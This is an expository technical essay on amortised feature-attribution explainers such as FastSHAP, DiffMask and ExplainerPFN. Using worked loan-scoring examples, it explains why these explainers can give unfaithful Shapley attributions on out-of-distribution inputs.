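# Unfaithful explanations from amortised explainers on out-of-distribution inputs

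## Feature attribution, learned explainers and faithfulness

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model, called the target model. For a given input, they give each feature (a column in a table, a word in a text, a patch of an image) a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) name content moderation, hiring and medical diagnosis as settings where people now rely on large models and need to know why a model gave its output.

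The attribution methods with the strongest mathematical justification are slow because they run the target model many times for each explanation. An amortised explainer is a second model, trained once on many inputs, that outputs attribution scores for a new input in a single pass. Its training shapes its outputs on inputs similar to the training data. On an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is unlike that data, it still returns a full set of scores, but they may misdescribe the target model.

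### One prediction taken apart

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan from three features: income, payment history and time in the current job. For one applicant it outputs 0.90. Measuring what each feature contributed means removing features and watching the output, but most models cannot run with a gap in the input. The usual remedy is a baseline, here an ordinary applicant whose values stand in for whatever has been removed. Write $x$ for the applicant, $x'$ for the baseline and $f$ for the target model. Keeping the features in a set $S$ and filling in the rest from the baseline gives

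$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the single-reference value function. With three features there are eight such sets. Let the lender's model behave as follows.

| Features kept from the applicant | Output of the target model |
|---|---|
| none (the baseline) | 0.50 |
| income | 0.60 |
| payment history | 0.70 |
| time in job | 0.50 |
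| income and payment history | 0.90 |
| income and time in job | 0.60 |
| payment history and time in job | 0.70 |
| all three | 0.90 |

Removing one feature at a time from the full input does not divide the credit properly. Removing the applicant's income lowers the output by 0.20 and removing the payment history lowers it by 0.30. These add up to 0.50, but the applicant's output is only 0.40 above the baseline. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives too low a total, 0.30 (0.10 plus 0.20). Income and payment history reinforce each other, so an attribution method needs a rule for splitting their joint effect.

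The Shapley value is such a rule. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a coalition among its members. For $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the set $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of a given size, so the formula averages the change within each size and then across sizes. Adding income to the empty set raises the output by 0.10. Adding it to a set of size one raises the output by 0.15 on average (0.20 alongside payment history, 0.10 alongside time in job), and adding it to both other features raises the output by 0.20. Income's attribution is the mean of these three changes, 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.25 for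 payment history and 0 for time in job.

These values add up to 0.40, the distance between the applicant's 0.90 and the baseline's 0.50. That always holds for Shapley values:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This is the efficiency property of Shapley values, which Sarpong and Commey call completeness. Time in job never changes the output, so it receives exactly zero, as any such feature does under Shapley values.

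These scores depend on the baseline. If the lender had picked a baseline applicant with the same income, income would have scored zero. Practitioners use a vector of zeros, the population mean, a blurred copy of an image, or an average over many examples from the data. They may also replace the removed features only with values that tend to occur together with the features kept. Sarpong and Commey point out that this conditional version agrees with plain replacement from the data only when the features are independent. Once someone has chosen the target model, the baseline and the rule, the correct attribution is a definite fact about the target model, and any attribution that differs from it is wrong.

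### From computation to prediction

The sum in the Shapley formula runs over all sets of features, so an exact calculation for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations of the target model. Ten features need 1,024 evaluations and twenty need about a million. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains image classifications by dividing each image into 196 patches, so an exact calculation would take about $10^{59}$ evaluations.

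Sampling reduces the number of model evaluations needed. One approach draws random orderings of the features, adds the features one by one in each order and averages the resulting changes in the model's output. With $m$ orderings, this takes $md + 1$ evaluations. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, fits a weighted linear regression to the target model's outputs on sampled feature sets. Both methods must repeat this process for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *FastSHAP* that, on three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy of their amortised explainer, which needs one pass.

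When the same kind of computation recurs for many inputs, Covert and colleagues note that one can either carry it out each time or train a network to predict its result. The second option is called amortisation because it spreads the computation used in training over many later explanations, each of which then takes very little. The network's training loss is an average over some distribution of inputs, the explainer's training distribution. In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) report run times on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset of about 27 seconds per image for the sampling method SHAP and 0.4 milliseconds for FastSHAP. They also note that a single explainer fitted to the whole distribution of explanations may be less accurate on any one input than a computation devoted to that input.

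Besides speed, another reason to amortise is to avoid hindsight bias, the error of dropping a feature because the prediction stays the same without it, even though the target model used it. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) amortise for this reason in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*. A search run separately on each input can drop any such feature, whereas a single rule learned across a dataset has less room to do so. Amortisation can therefore make an explanation more faithful to the target model as well as less faithful.

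Amortised explainers fall into three kinds according to their training signal, a division that follows the survey of earlier work by Covert and colleagues:

- Regression-based explainers imitate attributions that a slow method has already computed, exactly or with noise, for the training inputs.
- Objective-based explainers such as FastSHAP never see a computed attribution and instead minimise a loss whose minimiser is the attribution itself.
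- Mask-learning explainers output a mask, a choice of which features to keep, and training rewards them for keeping few features while preserving the prediction.

Papers do not always make these distinctions in the same way. Chuang and colleagues describe FastSHAP as trained on approximate Shapley labels, although its training algorithm does not use such labels. *Don't be fooled* (2023) groups FastSHAP with the mask-learning explainers L2X, INVASE and REAL-X because all four learn from inputs with features removed. The training signal is still the more useful criterion here because it determines which errors an explainer's training penalises.

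### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches how the target model arrives at its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people think should matter. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. The lender's model ignores the applicant's time in the job, so an attribution that gave this feature a score of 0.15 would be false. Many loan officers would still accept it, since steady employment sounds like a reason to expect repayment.

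In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) follow Jacovi and Goldberg in arguing that human annotations of the relevant words in a text cannot show that an explanation is faithful. The annotations record how people would solve the task, and a model may solve it differently. People often want explanations in order to find such differences, for example when a model relies on a spurious cue. Grading explanations by their plausibility would favour explainers that hide this reliance.

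Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example of an amortised explainer's error. A language model classified a review of a pizza place as negative. The slow, high-quality explanation attributed this to the words "not amazing". The amortised explainer, trained to approximate such explanations, missed those words and marked "Better than" instead. An attentive reader might catch this mistake, since "Better than" is an odd reason for a negative classification. If the explainer had instead marked another critical phrase that the target model had not relied on, the reader would have had no sign of the error.

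That comparison measures how far the explainer's output is from a reference explanation, the attribution that the slow method would give. Studies of attribution explainers mostly measure this distance because it can be computed. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get a reference for FastSHAP, and Covert and colleagues ran it with a million samples per input. A small distance is evidence of a good explanation only if the reference is good. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and others of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so at most a few of those methods can have been good guides to any one notion of importance. A large distance supports a firmer conclusion when the reference consists of exact Shapley values for a stated baseline. If an explainer's output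 is presented as those values but is far from them, it is inaccurate about the target model, whether or not Shapley values are a good measure of importance.

### Two shifts that are easy to confuse

The phrase "out of distribution" turns up in work on attribution in two senses, which concern different models and different inputs.

In one sense of "out-of-distribution", the complete, unmasked input is unlike the explainer's training data. A bank may train its explainer on applications from one region and then use it nationwide, or train it on last year's customers and keep using it through a recession. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, notes that a deployed amortised model is unlikely to receive inputs from the distribution it was trained on, and recommends reporting its out-of-distribution performance. The same input may still be in-distribution for the target model, which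 may have been trained on far more data than the explainer. If the input is out-of-distribution for both, the target model's prediction may be poor, but a faithful explanation of a poor prediction is still possible and is often what a user needs.

Masked inputs can also be out-of-distribution for the target model. Attribution methods feed it inputs such as a scan with grey squares or a record that joins half of one applicant's data to half of another's, and a model trained on complete inputs may give erratic outputs for them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose predictions shift towards "healthy" when irrelevant regions of a scan are masked, even though the tumour remains visible. Attributions computed from such outputs partly measure the effect of the masking itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan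 and colleagues, 2021) raises the same objection to early amortised explainers that scored their masks with the original model.

The masking problem also affects slow methods that use no learned explainer. Exact Shapley values computed with a poorly chosen baseline are fully exposed to it. Only the shift in the explainer's inputs is specific to amortisation, and fixing the masking problem does not remove that shift. For masked inputs, FastSHAP by default replaces the target model with a surrogate trained to reproduce the target model's predictions when features are missing. This gives the explainer a better training signal, but the surrogate and the explainer both learn from the same distribution of complete inputs, so an unusual applicant can still fall outside the explainer's training distribution.

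### The argument for undetected error

The worry about amortised explainers on unfamiliar inputs rests on three premises.

1. Training constrains the explainer only where its training distribution has data. Even the best available guarantee has this limit. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently flexible network and the efficiency property enforced, the optimal FastSHAP explainer returns exact Shapley values for inputs drawn from the training distribution, apart from a set of probability zero. Two explainers that differ only outside that distribution have the same training loss.

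2. The target model's output can depend on different features elsewhere. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues describe data in which one feature acts as a switch: when it is positive, one group of features determines the outcome, and when it is negative, another group does. Suppose a target model has learned both branches, while every input in the explainer's training data has a positive switch. An explainer that goes on crediting the first group when the switch turns negative will have made no error in training.

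3. Nothing in a single forward pass of the explainer checks its output against the target model. FastSHAP's normalisation step comes nearest. It takes the prediction with all features and with none, compares the difference with the sum of the explainer's scores, and spreads any discrepancy equally over the features. Jethani and colleagues show that this moves the scores closer to the true Shapley values, but it corrects only their total. Scores of 0.15 for income, 0.10 for payment history and 0.15 for time in job add up to the required 0.40, so the step would leave them as they are, wrong in two places out of three. With a mask-learning explainer, a user can run the target model again on the features kept. That is an extra computation outside the explainer's pass, and because of hindsight bias a surviving prediction does not prove that the target model ignored the rest.

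An amortised explainer can return an unfaithful attribution for an input outside its training distribution, with the same format and number of decimal places as a faithful one and no sign of error.

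## What training determines and what it leaves open

An amortised explainer's training loss is an average that weights inputs by how often they occur in training, so inputs that never occur have no weight. For explainers that output scores, regression on sampled attributions and FastSHAP's weighted least-squares objective both have this form. Below, $g(x)$ is the explainer's vector of scores at the input $x$, $\phi(x)$ is the vector of true Shapley values there, and $p$ is the explainer's training distribution.

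### Regression on noisy attributions

The most direct approach computes $\phi(x)$ for many training inputs and fits the explainer to these labels by minimising

$$L(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\lVert g(x) - \phi(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Exact labels take too much computation when there are many features, so Covert and colleagues replace each one with a quickly computed random estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$ and leave the rest of the loss unchanged. They call this stochastic amortisation.

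Such estimates can come from a single random ordering of the features. For the loan applicant, putting income before payment history credits income with 0.10 and payment history with 0.30. The opposite ordering credits each with 0.20. Both estimates are wrong, but the two orderings are equally likely, so the estimates average to the Shapley values, 0.15 for income and 0.25 for payment history.

An explainer trained on squared error learns this average. Adding and subtracting $\phi(x)$ inside the noisy loss gives

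$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g - \tilde\phi \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g - \phi \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \phi - \tilde\phi \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g - \phi)\cdot(\phi - \tilde\phi)\bigr].$$

At any fixed input, $g - \phi$ is constant and, if the estimate is unbiased, $\phi - \tilde\phi$ averages to zero, so the last term vanishes. The middle term does not involve the explainer, so the noisy loss and the exact loss have the same minimiser. For the loan applicant, the middle term is 0.005, so an explainer that outputs the exact Shapley values has a noisy loss of 0.005, and any other output has a higher loss.

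If the labels are biased, meaning that the estimates centre on the wrong values, the explainer learns those values however much data it sees. Covert and colleagues expect KernelSHAP to be a good source of labels because its bias shrinks as it samples more feature sets. They expect SGD-Shapley, an estimator based on gradient descent, to be a poor source because it has a known, non-negligible bias. Variance in the labels is less harmful because it only slows training. For a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss that grows with the variance of the labels and shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

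A training set usually holds one noisy label per input, so in practice the averaging happens across similar inputs. If a thousand applicants are alike, a smooth function cannot fit the noise in every label and predicts values near the mean. An applicant with no close neighbours in the data has no similar labels to average with. The network can fit that applicant's single noisy label or ignore it, and neither yields the Shapley values.

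### The FastSHAP objective

FastSHAP needs no labels because Shapley values solve an optimisation problem. Suppose one tries to predict the change in output from keeping a set of features, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, by adding up one score for each feature in the set. Among all scores with the correct total, the Shapley values give the smallest weighted squared error. Jethani and colleagues use that error as the training loss:

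$$L(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim q}\Bigl( v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x) \Bigr)^2, \qquad q(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

The sets $S$ range over everything except the empty set and the full set, and for a classifier the loss also averages over classes.

With three features, all six such sets have equal weight. For the loan applicant, the squared errors of the Shapley values sum to 0.01 over the six sets. The false scores from the previous section (0.15, 0.10 and 0.15) have the same total as the Shapley values, but their squared errors sum to 0.10. The objective therefore penalises a misattribution that a check on the total would miss, though only during training and only for applicants in the training data.

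The correct Shapley values leave an error of 0.01 because income and payment history interact, and no set of additive scores can reproduce an interaction. The training loss therefore doesn't reliably show how far the explainer is from the Shapley values.

The requirement of a correct total enters through FastSHAP's normalisation step, the even-spread correction, which in symbols is

$$g_i^{\text{eff}}(x) = g_i(x) + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl( v_x(\text{all}) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{j} g_j(x) \Bigr).$$

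Without the requirement that they add up to 0.40, the scores that minimise the loss for the loan applicant are 0.13, 0.23 and −0.02, which add up to only 0.34. Splitting the missing 0.06 equally adds 0.02 to each score and gives the exact Shapley values, 0.15, 0.25 and 0. This works for any target model, because the unconstrained minimiser misses every feature's Shapley value by the same amount.

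For scores that are not at the minimum, the correction projects them onto the set of scores with the right total. By Pythagoras' theorem, this can only reduce their distance to the Shapley values. On census data, Jethani and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it applied during training as well.

### When the optimum is exact

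Both objectives average one term per input, and the minimiser of each term is the vector of Shapley values for that input. A sufficiently flexible explainer can minimise every term separately, and so can recover the Shapley values exactly.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) gives a version for agents that choose actions in a sequence of states. The optimal explainer is exact for every state of positive probability if its function class contains the true Shapley function for those states, training reaches the global minimum, and the training states come from the distribution that the agent visits. With continuous features, any single input has probability zero, so the FastSHAP result holds "almost surely" under the training distribution. If the explainer and the Shapley function are both continuous, the explainer is exact throughout the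 region that the distribution covers.

Summaries of the result can omit the restriction to that region. The 2022 review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* states that the globally optimal explainer outputs exact Shapley values, without specifying in that sentence which inputs this applies to.

Real training also falls short of the assumptions within the region, partly because data are finite. Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, used reinforcement learning to train an explainer to choose which image patches to keep, once on 50,000 ImageNet images and once on 1.3 million. They then masked patches in test images, starting with those the explainer ranked highest, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell. The area under that curve, where lower is better, was 0.357 for the smaller training set and 0.322 for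 the larger. Each explainer made one pass over its data, so the second also had far more training steps, and the improvement could come from the extra data, the extra steps or both. FastSHAP seems to need less data. Jethani and colleagues found that, after training on a quarter of a dataset of about 9,500 images, it beat most of the slower methods they tested.

The explainer's capacity is also limited. In theory, a large enough neural network is guaranteed to approximate a Shapley function only if that function is continuous. Jethani and colleagues point out that it is continuous when a neural surrogate supplies the values $v(S)$. It is not continuous for a decision tree queried directly, because the tree's output jumps at each split. When a network cannot fit every input, minimising the loss favours accuracy on the common ones.

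Reweighting the data can partly compensate for a mismatch between distributions. Beechey and Şimşek consider an agent that can no longer gather new experience and has only states stored from its earlier training. They weight each stored state by how much more likely the current agent is than its earlier version to take the action recorded there. In a 53-state version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, this lowered the error of the learned value function, but fresh data from the current agent lowered it further. Reweighting cannot add missing states, so, as they note, the method's usefulness depends on whether the stored data include the states the current agent visits.

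### A feature with no effect in training

Take a target model with two features,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,\max(0,\, x_2 - 1),$$

and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. A lender's risk score might behave like this if $x_2$ were months of arrears: up to one month changes nothing, and each further month adds 10. Suppose the explainer's training inputs are uniform on the square where both features lie between 0 and 1, because nobody in the training data was more than a month behind.

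On that square the second term is always zero, so the target model reduces to $x_1$. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the Shapley value of each feature is its weight times its value, so the correct attribution on the square is $(x_1, 0)$. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) uses this closed form to show how knowledge of a model's structure can reduce the computation needed. A linear explainer can learn this attribution exactly, with zero loss under either objective.

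Now an applicant arrives at $(0.5, 2)$. Four evaluations of the target model give the correct attribution.

| Features kept | Input to the target model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| second | (0, 2) | 10 |
| both | (0.5, 2) | 10.5 |

The two features do not interact, so the Shapley values are $(0.5, 10)$. The explainer returns $(0.5, 0)$, assigning zero to the feature that contributes almost all of the score.

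The even-spread correction does not fix this. The scores add up to 0.5, but the target model's output is 10.5 above the baseline, so the correction adds half of the missing 10 to each feature and gives $(5.5, 5)$. The total is now right, but both entries are wrong, including the one that was right before. The guarantee still holds, since the distance to the Shapley values has fallen from 10 to about 7.1. The correction was exact for the loan applicant because the error was the same for every feature. Outside the training distribution, we have no reason to expect an even error, and here all of it is in one feature.

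A more flexible explainer would have the same problem. Suppose a second target model outputs $x_1$. It agrees with $f$ everywhere on the training square, and replacing features with zeros never moves an input outside the square. Every label, loss value and gradient is therefore identical for the two models, and the same training run produces the same explainer for both. At $(0.5, 2)$, however, the correct scores are $(0.5, 10)$ for $f$ and $(0.5, 0)$ for the second model. No choice of architecture or optimiser can give correct scores for both, because the training data do not distinguish them.

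Training constrains the explainer's output on very rare inputs almost as little as on inputs with zero probability. Suppose one training applicant in 100,000 had two months of arrears. The linear explainer's squared error on that applicant is 100, which adds only 0.001 to the average loss. About nine in ten training sets of 10,000 applicants would contain no such case.

### Two features that always move together

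In the arrears example, the new input lay outside the range of the training data, and the uncorrected scores had the wrong total. An attribution can be unfaithful without either sign. Let the target model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, again with a zero baseline, and let every training input have $x_1 = x_2$. The correct attribution is $(x_1, x_2)$. An explainer that outputs $(x_2, x_1)$ instead has zero training error, because the two attributions are equal on all the training data. At the input $(3, 1)$, it returns $(1, 3)$, but the Shapley values are $(3, 1)$. Its scores sum to 4, the correct total, so the efficiency correction does not change them.

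Each feature of an out-of-distribution input may have an ordinary value. Training inputs such as $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$ already contain the values 1 and 3, so an input that combines the two is new only in the combination. Checking the range of each column would not flag that input.

The swapped explainer is one of many. For any number $a$, the explainer

$$g(x) = \bigl(a x_1 + (1-a) x_2,\; (1-a) x_1 + a x_2\bigr)$$

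fits the training data perfectly and has the correct total at every input. Setting $a = 1$ gives the true attribution and $a = 0$ the swapped one. Gradient descent on a linear explainer that starts from zero weights finds neither. The two inputs are always equal, so their weights receive equal updates and end up equal, which means $a = 1/2$. That explainer returns $(2, 2)$ at $(3, 1)$, which makes two unequal contributions look the same.

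The feature sets used in training do not prevent this. FastSHAP evaluates the target model at masked inputs such as $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, where the features differ, but those evaluations determine the right scores for the complete input $(3, 3)$. The explainer never has to produce scores for a complete input whose features differ.

Real features are seldom identical, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. The squared error of the swapped explainer is $2(x_1 - x_2)^2$. If the two features typically differ by 0.01, its average loss is about 0.0002, so training only slightly favours the correct explainer. The convergence bound of Covert and colleagues reflects the same weakness. Its denominator contains a measure of how much the training inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If the two features are always equal, that measure is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

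### Explaining without the target model

Unlike FastSHAP and stochastic amortisation, which query the target model on the training inputs, *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) never queries it. It takes a table of inputs with the target model's predictions and returns a score for every feature in every row. It is meant for cases where only the company that owns the model can query it, such as when a loan applicant challenges a refusal or a regulator conducts an audit.

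They train the explainer entirely on synthetic tasks. For each task, their program draws a random causal graph and generates a table of data from it. It then trains a small neural network on part of the table and computes that network's Shapley values, exactly when there are few features and by sampling when there are more. The explainer is a transformer pre-trained on hundreds of thousands of these tables to infer the Shapley values from the inputs and predictions. For each Shapley value, it produces a probability distribution and outputs the mean.

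Such an explainer cannot be faithful to every target model, as Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge, because models with identical predictions on the data can have different Shapley values. If $x_1 = x_2$ on every row, as in the earlier example, the models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ make the same predictions. At $(1, 1)$, with a zero baseline, their Shapley values are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. An explainer given only the rows and the predictions must return the same scores for all three models, and those scores are wrong for at least two of them.

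They reply that the explainer is meant to produce attributions that are "true to the data" rather than "true to the model", a distinction they take from earlier work. Its output is then an average over the models and data-generating processes that the synthetic training makes probable, given the table.

This is a coherent description of what can be learned without access, and one definition of the Shapley value supports it. Under that definition, removed features take only values that occur together with the features kept, so every $v(S)$ is an average of predictions over the data. Models that agree throughout the data distribution therefore have the same Shapley values. The ambiguity comes from plain replacement, which evaluates the target model at combinations such as $(1, 0)$ that the data do not contain.

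But the reply gives up the kind of faithfulness that matters to an auditor. Fonseca and Stoyanovich mention people who want to ensure that a model does not distinguish by race or gender. Suppose that one lender's model uses race and another's uses a postcode that almost always coincides with race in the data. Their predictions may be indistinguishable, and the auditor cannot tell which model is in use from an attribution based on predictions alone. An average attribution may also match none of the candidate models. If the only candidates were $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, and they were equally likely, the mean attribution would be $(1, 1)$, which is wrong for both.

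The measured results are consistent with this. Correlations with the SHAP values of actual random forests ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across eleven datasets. Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe the method as a triage tool and recommend checking important findings against methods that have access to the model. They also tested corrections that don't need this access. On synthetic data, forcing each row's scores to sum to the correct total lowered the average correlation with the true values. Correlations improved only when they recentred and rescaled the scores before forcing the total.

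An explainer trained with model access is in a similar position on inputs outside its training distribution. For the applicant with two months of arrears, the explainer's score for the second feature came from extending a linear function beyond the square, and no query to the target model in that region influenced it.

### Direct computation on the same inputs

Slow methods also have problems with unusual inputs, but amortisation adds further problems in both worked examples. Direct computation at $(0.5, 2)$ evaluates the target model at that input and its masked versions, and returns $(0.5, 10)$. At $(3, 1)$ the outputs are 0, 3, 1 and 4, and the method returns $(3, 1)$. Direct computation needs no earlier training on such inputs.

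With more features, a direct method has to sample, so its estimate is noisy. The noise shrinks as the number of samples grows, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The amortised explainer's error at $(0.5, 2)$ does not shrink with more training data from the unit square. On inputs that resemble the training data, however, the amortised explainer can be more accurate. Covert and colleagues report that amortisation outperformed separate estimates for each input at the same computing budget, because the explainer pools information from many similar cases.

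Direct methods also have the masking problem, but they still measure the target model's behaviour, even on implausible combinations of features. Methods that fill in removed features from an estimated conditional distribution avoid many such combinations, but Fonseca and Stoyanovich note that errors in that estimate carry over to their explanations.

The objection is strongest when a direct method runs on a learned surrogate. Jethani and colleagues test a variant of KernelSHAP that takes its values $v(S)$ from the same kind of surrogate that FastSHAP uses by default. A surrogate fitted only on the unit square could output $x_1$ for every complete input. KernelSHAP would then give the second feature zero credit at $(0.5, 2)$, just as the amortised explainer does. The even-spread correction would not help either, because it would use the surrogate's predictions in place of the target model's,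 so the missing 10 would not appear in the total.

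## Explainers that learn which inputs to keep

Mask-learning explainers learn which features to keep without being trained to imitate existing attributions. DiffMask, by De Cao and colleagues, and the closely related GraphMask, by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, both appeared in 2020. Both groups chose amortisation partly because they expected it to make explanations more faithful. Their argument is good, but it depends on sharing one rule across all inputs, which also makes the explanations less reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

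### From hidden states to a mask

DiffMask explains transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer, called a hidden state. DiffMask produces and tests a mask in four steps:

1. It runs the target model on the complete input and stores the output and the hidden states.
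2. Small classifiers, one per layer, take the hidden states and vote on each token. A token stays ($z_i = 1$) only if every classifier up to a chosen layer votes to keep it. One vote against it is enough to drop it ($z_i = 0$).
3. It replaces each dropped token $x_i$ with a baseline vector $b$, so the masked input is $\hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$.
4. It runs the target model again on $\hat x$ and compares the new output with the original one.

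Training adjusts the classifiers and the baseline but not the target model. De Cao and colleagues object to using a vector of zeros as a simpler baseline because this assumes that zeros carry no information for the target model.

GraphMask explains graph neural networks, in which nodes exchange messages along edges at every layer. Its classifier takes the states of two connected nodes and the message between them, and outputs whether to keep the message. GraphMask replaces each dropped message with a learned baseline for that layer. It then runs the network again, computing each layer's node states from the masked messages below it.

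Both methods look for the smallest mask that keeps the output within a tolerance $m$ of the original. DiffMask states this as a separate constraint for every training input. Such a problem is generally intractable, so both methods fold the constraints into one objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\phi,\, b}\; \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \Bigl( \lVert z(x) \rVert_0 + \lambda \bigl( D[f(x) \,\Vert\, f(\hat x)] - m \bigr) \Bigr).$$

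Here $\lVert z(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features kept, $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, $\phi$ denotes the classifiers' weights, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the explainer's training set. A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so during training both methods sample each $z_i$ from a distribution that often gives exact zeros but still lets gradients through. After training, a token's attribution is the probability that its mask value is nonzero.

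The objective enforces the tolerance only loosely, even on the training data. It uses one multiplier for all inputs, which rises or falls with the sum of $D - m$ over the training set, so training controls only the average divergence. For sentiment classification, De Cao and colleagues set $m$ to 0.5, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the target model is certain of a class, a divergence of 0.5 means that masking lowers the class's probability from 1 to 0.61. But nine inputs with a divergence of 0.3 and one with 2.3 also average 0.5, and on that last input masking lowers the probability to 0.10. The objective guarantees nothing for a new input, because the classifiers output a mask without evaluating the constraint.

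On held-out data, masking barely changed the models' average scores. In the sentiment test, DiffMask dropped 46.3% of the tokens, and the target model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 37.9% to 38.3%. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages in a question-answering network, whose accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Both scores compare predictions with the correct answers, so they could stay level while some predictions changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

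### The case for a shared rule

The alternative to a shared classifier is to search each input separately for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction. De Cao and colleagues give an example with a model that answers questions about a text. The question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave the practice grounds and hotels of both teams. Exact search kept little more than the answer and removed even the question. The model's prediction stayed the same because it had nothing else to choose, but it may still have used the question when it had the whole passage. DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practice" in both sentences and the names that could have been answers.

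A shared rule can avoid this hindsight bias. Suppose a lender's model counts an applicant's solvent guarantors and approves the loan if there is at least one. If an applicant has two, either one is enough for approval, so a search keeps one and drops the other, although the model counted both. Now suppose a single classifier, trained on many applications, decides whether to keep each guarantor from that guarantor's record alone. Dropping solvent guarantors would turn approvals into refusals, and the classifier cannot drop only the spare ones, because one record does not show how many others there are. It therefore keeps every solvent guarantor.

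Some bias remains even here. The classifier learns to drop insolvent guarantors because removing them never changes the decision, even though the model had to check them too.

The example also shows that sharing alone is not enough. A flexible classifier with access to the whole application could learn to keep only the first solvent guarantor, which would lower its training loss because the objective counts the features kept. With unlimited capacity and full information, the shared classifier would produce the same masks as the search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore both share the classifier's parameters across examples and restrict its input to information available in the target model at that layer. Both papers criticise an earlier method by Schulz and others because its mask predictor also has access to later layers.

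In DiffMask this protection must weaken with depth. At the bottom layer, a token's hidden state describes little more than the token itself, but at the top it contains information from much of the rest of the text and comes close to determining the output. A classifier that uses the top layers can therefore adapt its mask to the outcome without any formal look-ahead. In the question-answering model, De Cao and colleagues found that DiffMask dropped more than 95% of the tokens at the higher layers, usually without changing the prediction. They interpret this as showing what the model "knows" at each depth. One would also expect this result if the masks became more like those found by a search.

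Both groups tested the argument on artificial counting tasks with known ground truth, where the shared classifier did much better than the search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested it on a real question-answering model by training a version of GraphMask separately on each input. This version placed 91.0% of the kept messages in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer, while the shared version placed 19.6% and 51.6% there, respectively. When they removed all messages from one layer at a time, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 33.1% without the bottom layer but only to 52.0% without the top layer, so the shared version reflects much better which layer the network relies on more.

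When the same researchers removed every message that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, accuracy was still 45.2%. Removing every message from the bottom layer alone reduced accuracy more, so part of that drop probably came from disrupting the layers above rather than from losing information.

Sharing one learned baseline across thousands of inputs with different predictions also prevents it from encoding each input's whole prediction. When De Cao and colleagues trained DiffMask on one input at a time, the baseline adapted to that input and could encode the whole prediction, so DiffMask masked every hidden state at every layer and still met its objective.

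### A shared rule on an unfamiliar input

Suppose every guarantor in the explainer's training data lived in the lender's country. Foreign guarantors have their credit rating in a different field of the record. The target model handles that field correctly because its training data was more varied, but the explainer's classifier has never had to use it. On a foreign record, the field the classifier normally relies on is empty, so the classifier treats the guarantor as insolvent and drops them.

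An applicant has one domestic and one foreign guarantor, both solvent, and the mask keeps only the domestic one. A search with hindsight bias might return the same mask, but it would have run the target model on this application. It could have kept either guarantor, and it would have kept the foreign one if only that one had been solvent. The shared classifier drops foreign guarantors in every case because it applies a rule learned from one population to another.

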